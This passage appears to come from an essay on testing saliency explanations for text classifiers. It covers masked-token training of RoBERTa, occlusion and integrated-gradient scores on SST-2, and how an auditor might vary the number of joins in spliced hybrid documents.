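In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) trained RoBERTa on 16 datasets, masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each batch. Accuracy on unmasked texts did not fall. To test whether masked texts were out-of-distribution, they statistically compared the network's internal activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Masked texts often failed this test when the model was trained without the added masking, but consistently passed when it was trained with it,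 except on a few datasets when every token was masked.

Saliency methods that mask words did especially well on these models. On SST-2, Madsen and colleagues masked words in the order each method ranked them and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they masked random words. The average extra fall was 51.6 points for a signed version of occlusion, 31.8 for signed integrated gradients and 12.2 for the gradient norm. Occlusion had been unreliable on the 2018 hybrids, perhaps partly because those classifiers had not been trained on texts with blanked-out words, so occlusion ran them on inputs that were both spliced and damaged. The new result doesn't prove this, because the score also works by masking, and Madsen and colleagues did not measure it on ordinarily trained models, for which they consider it invalid.

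All these remedies replace the classifier that needed explaining with a specially trained one. Its accuracy may be nearly the same. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, training with hidden tokens lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and the changes listed in the paper's supplement range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.1. But classifiers with equal accuracy can still rely on different words.

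Madsen and colleagues avoid this by deploying the specially trained model, so the model they test is the one people rely on. This works for a developer building a new classifier, but not for an auditor examining an existing one.

Training a classifier on hybrids labeled in proportion to the text from each source would teach it to treat each sentence according to the document it came from. The hybrid test assumes that classifiers do this, so the assumption would become more accurate for that classifier. However, its test results would be a poorer guide to classifiers not trained on hybrids.

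An auditor can instead keep the same classifier and vary the number of joins in each hybrid. A hybrid of two half-reviews has one join, while a hybrid of ten single sentences has nine. If the ranking of the saliency methods stays the same as the number of joins falls from nine to one, splicing probably has little effect on it. If the ranking changes steadily, the results with one join are probably the better guide to ordinary documents.
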